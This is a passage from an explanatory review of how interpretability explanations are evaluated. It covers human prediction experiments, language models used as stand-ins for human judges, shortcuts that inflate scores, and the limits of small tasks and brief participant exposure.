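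The 80 per cent figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new pictures were also extreme cases. When the researchers chose slightly less extreme pictures for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial examples it was close to chance. So people could recognise what activates a unit most, but they had a poor idea of how it behaves in general.

Cammarata, by contrast, reports that neurons in larger versions of InceptionV1 have more specific meanings. The two results may be compatible, because he varied the size of one design while Zimmermann and colleagues compared different designs. He also has years of practice at reading neurons, and their participants had only 18 pictures to learn from.

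### Language models in place of people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Many researchers therefore have a language model make the predictions instead of people, as Goodfire did when it tested its neuron descriptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends this by citing a positive correlation between predictability scores and people's judgements of how useful explanations are. But such judgements are weak support, because the students' ratings did not predict whether explanations helped them.

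Hong and Roth compared people and language models directly. Explanations raised the accuracy of a strong judge model by about 15 percentage points and that of a weaker one by about 30, compared with two points for people. The conditions differed somewhat, because the judge models first decided whether they could infer an answer, whereas people always had to guess. But on the questions people had answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

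A language model may also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts, half of which it had labelled wrongly. A language model that always gave the correct label would score 50 per cent. But some scored above 70 per cent when given only the task and the category names, which means they shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Explanations then added little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words like "teeth" and another with words like "professor", but the average score was the same with both.

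Hiding the category names creates another problem, because an explanation can then help just by revealing that "Class 0" means surgeon. Poché and colleagues built an explanation that did only this, and it beat every real method they tested. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline, using several language models, and choosing tasks that the models cannot easily solve alone. The language models they used in place of people had at most 15 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

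If a stand-in predicts better with an explanation, and researchers have ruled out such shortcuts, the explanation must contain usable information about the model. A person might still fail to find or understand it, for example by losing track of eight coefficients that a language model can easily combine. Conversely, a stand-in that already knows the task may ignore an explanation that would help a person.

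These tests can still expose explanations that only sound good. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), rewriting the most influential piece of evidence as fluent prose only very slightly improved a language model's predictions of another model's answers. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes using such predictions as a training objective, by rewarding a model for explanations that let an outside judge predict its behaviour. If the judge is a language model, training could favour explanations that work better for it than for people.

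### Small tasks and short exposure

The experiments with people used much simpler tasks than those where explanations matter most. The regression had at most eight inputs, and most of the other tests asked for one of two answers. Predicting a yes or no is much easier than predicting what a chatbot will write, and Hong and Roth note that real users ask open-ended questions and hold long conversations.

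Most participants were also lay people or students with little time to learn. In the first house-price experiment, they saw ten flats before the test. Hase and Bansal's students could not look back at the 16 examples while making predictions, and some said they had trouble remembering what they learned. Estate agents, doctors or engineers might make better use of the same explanations, and would know more about which cases are unusual. They might also learn how a model behaves by working with it for months, with or without an explanation, which a single session cannot measure.
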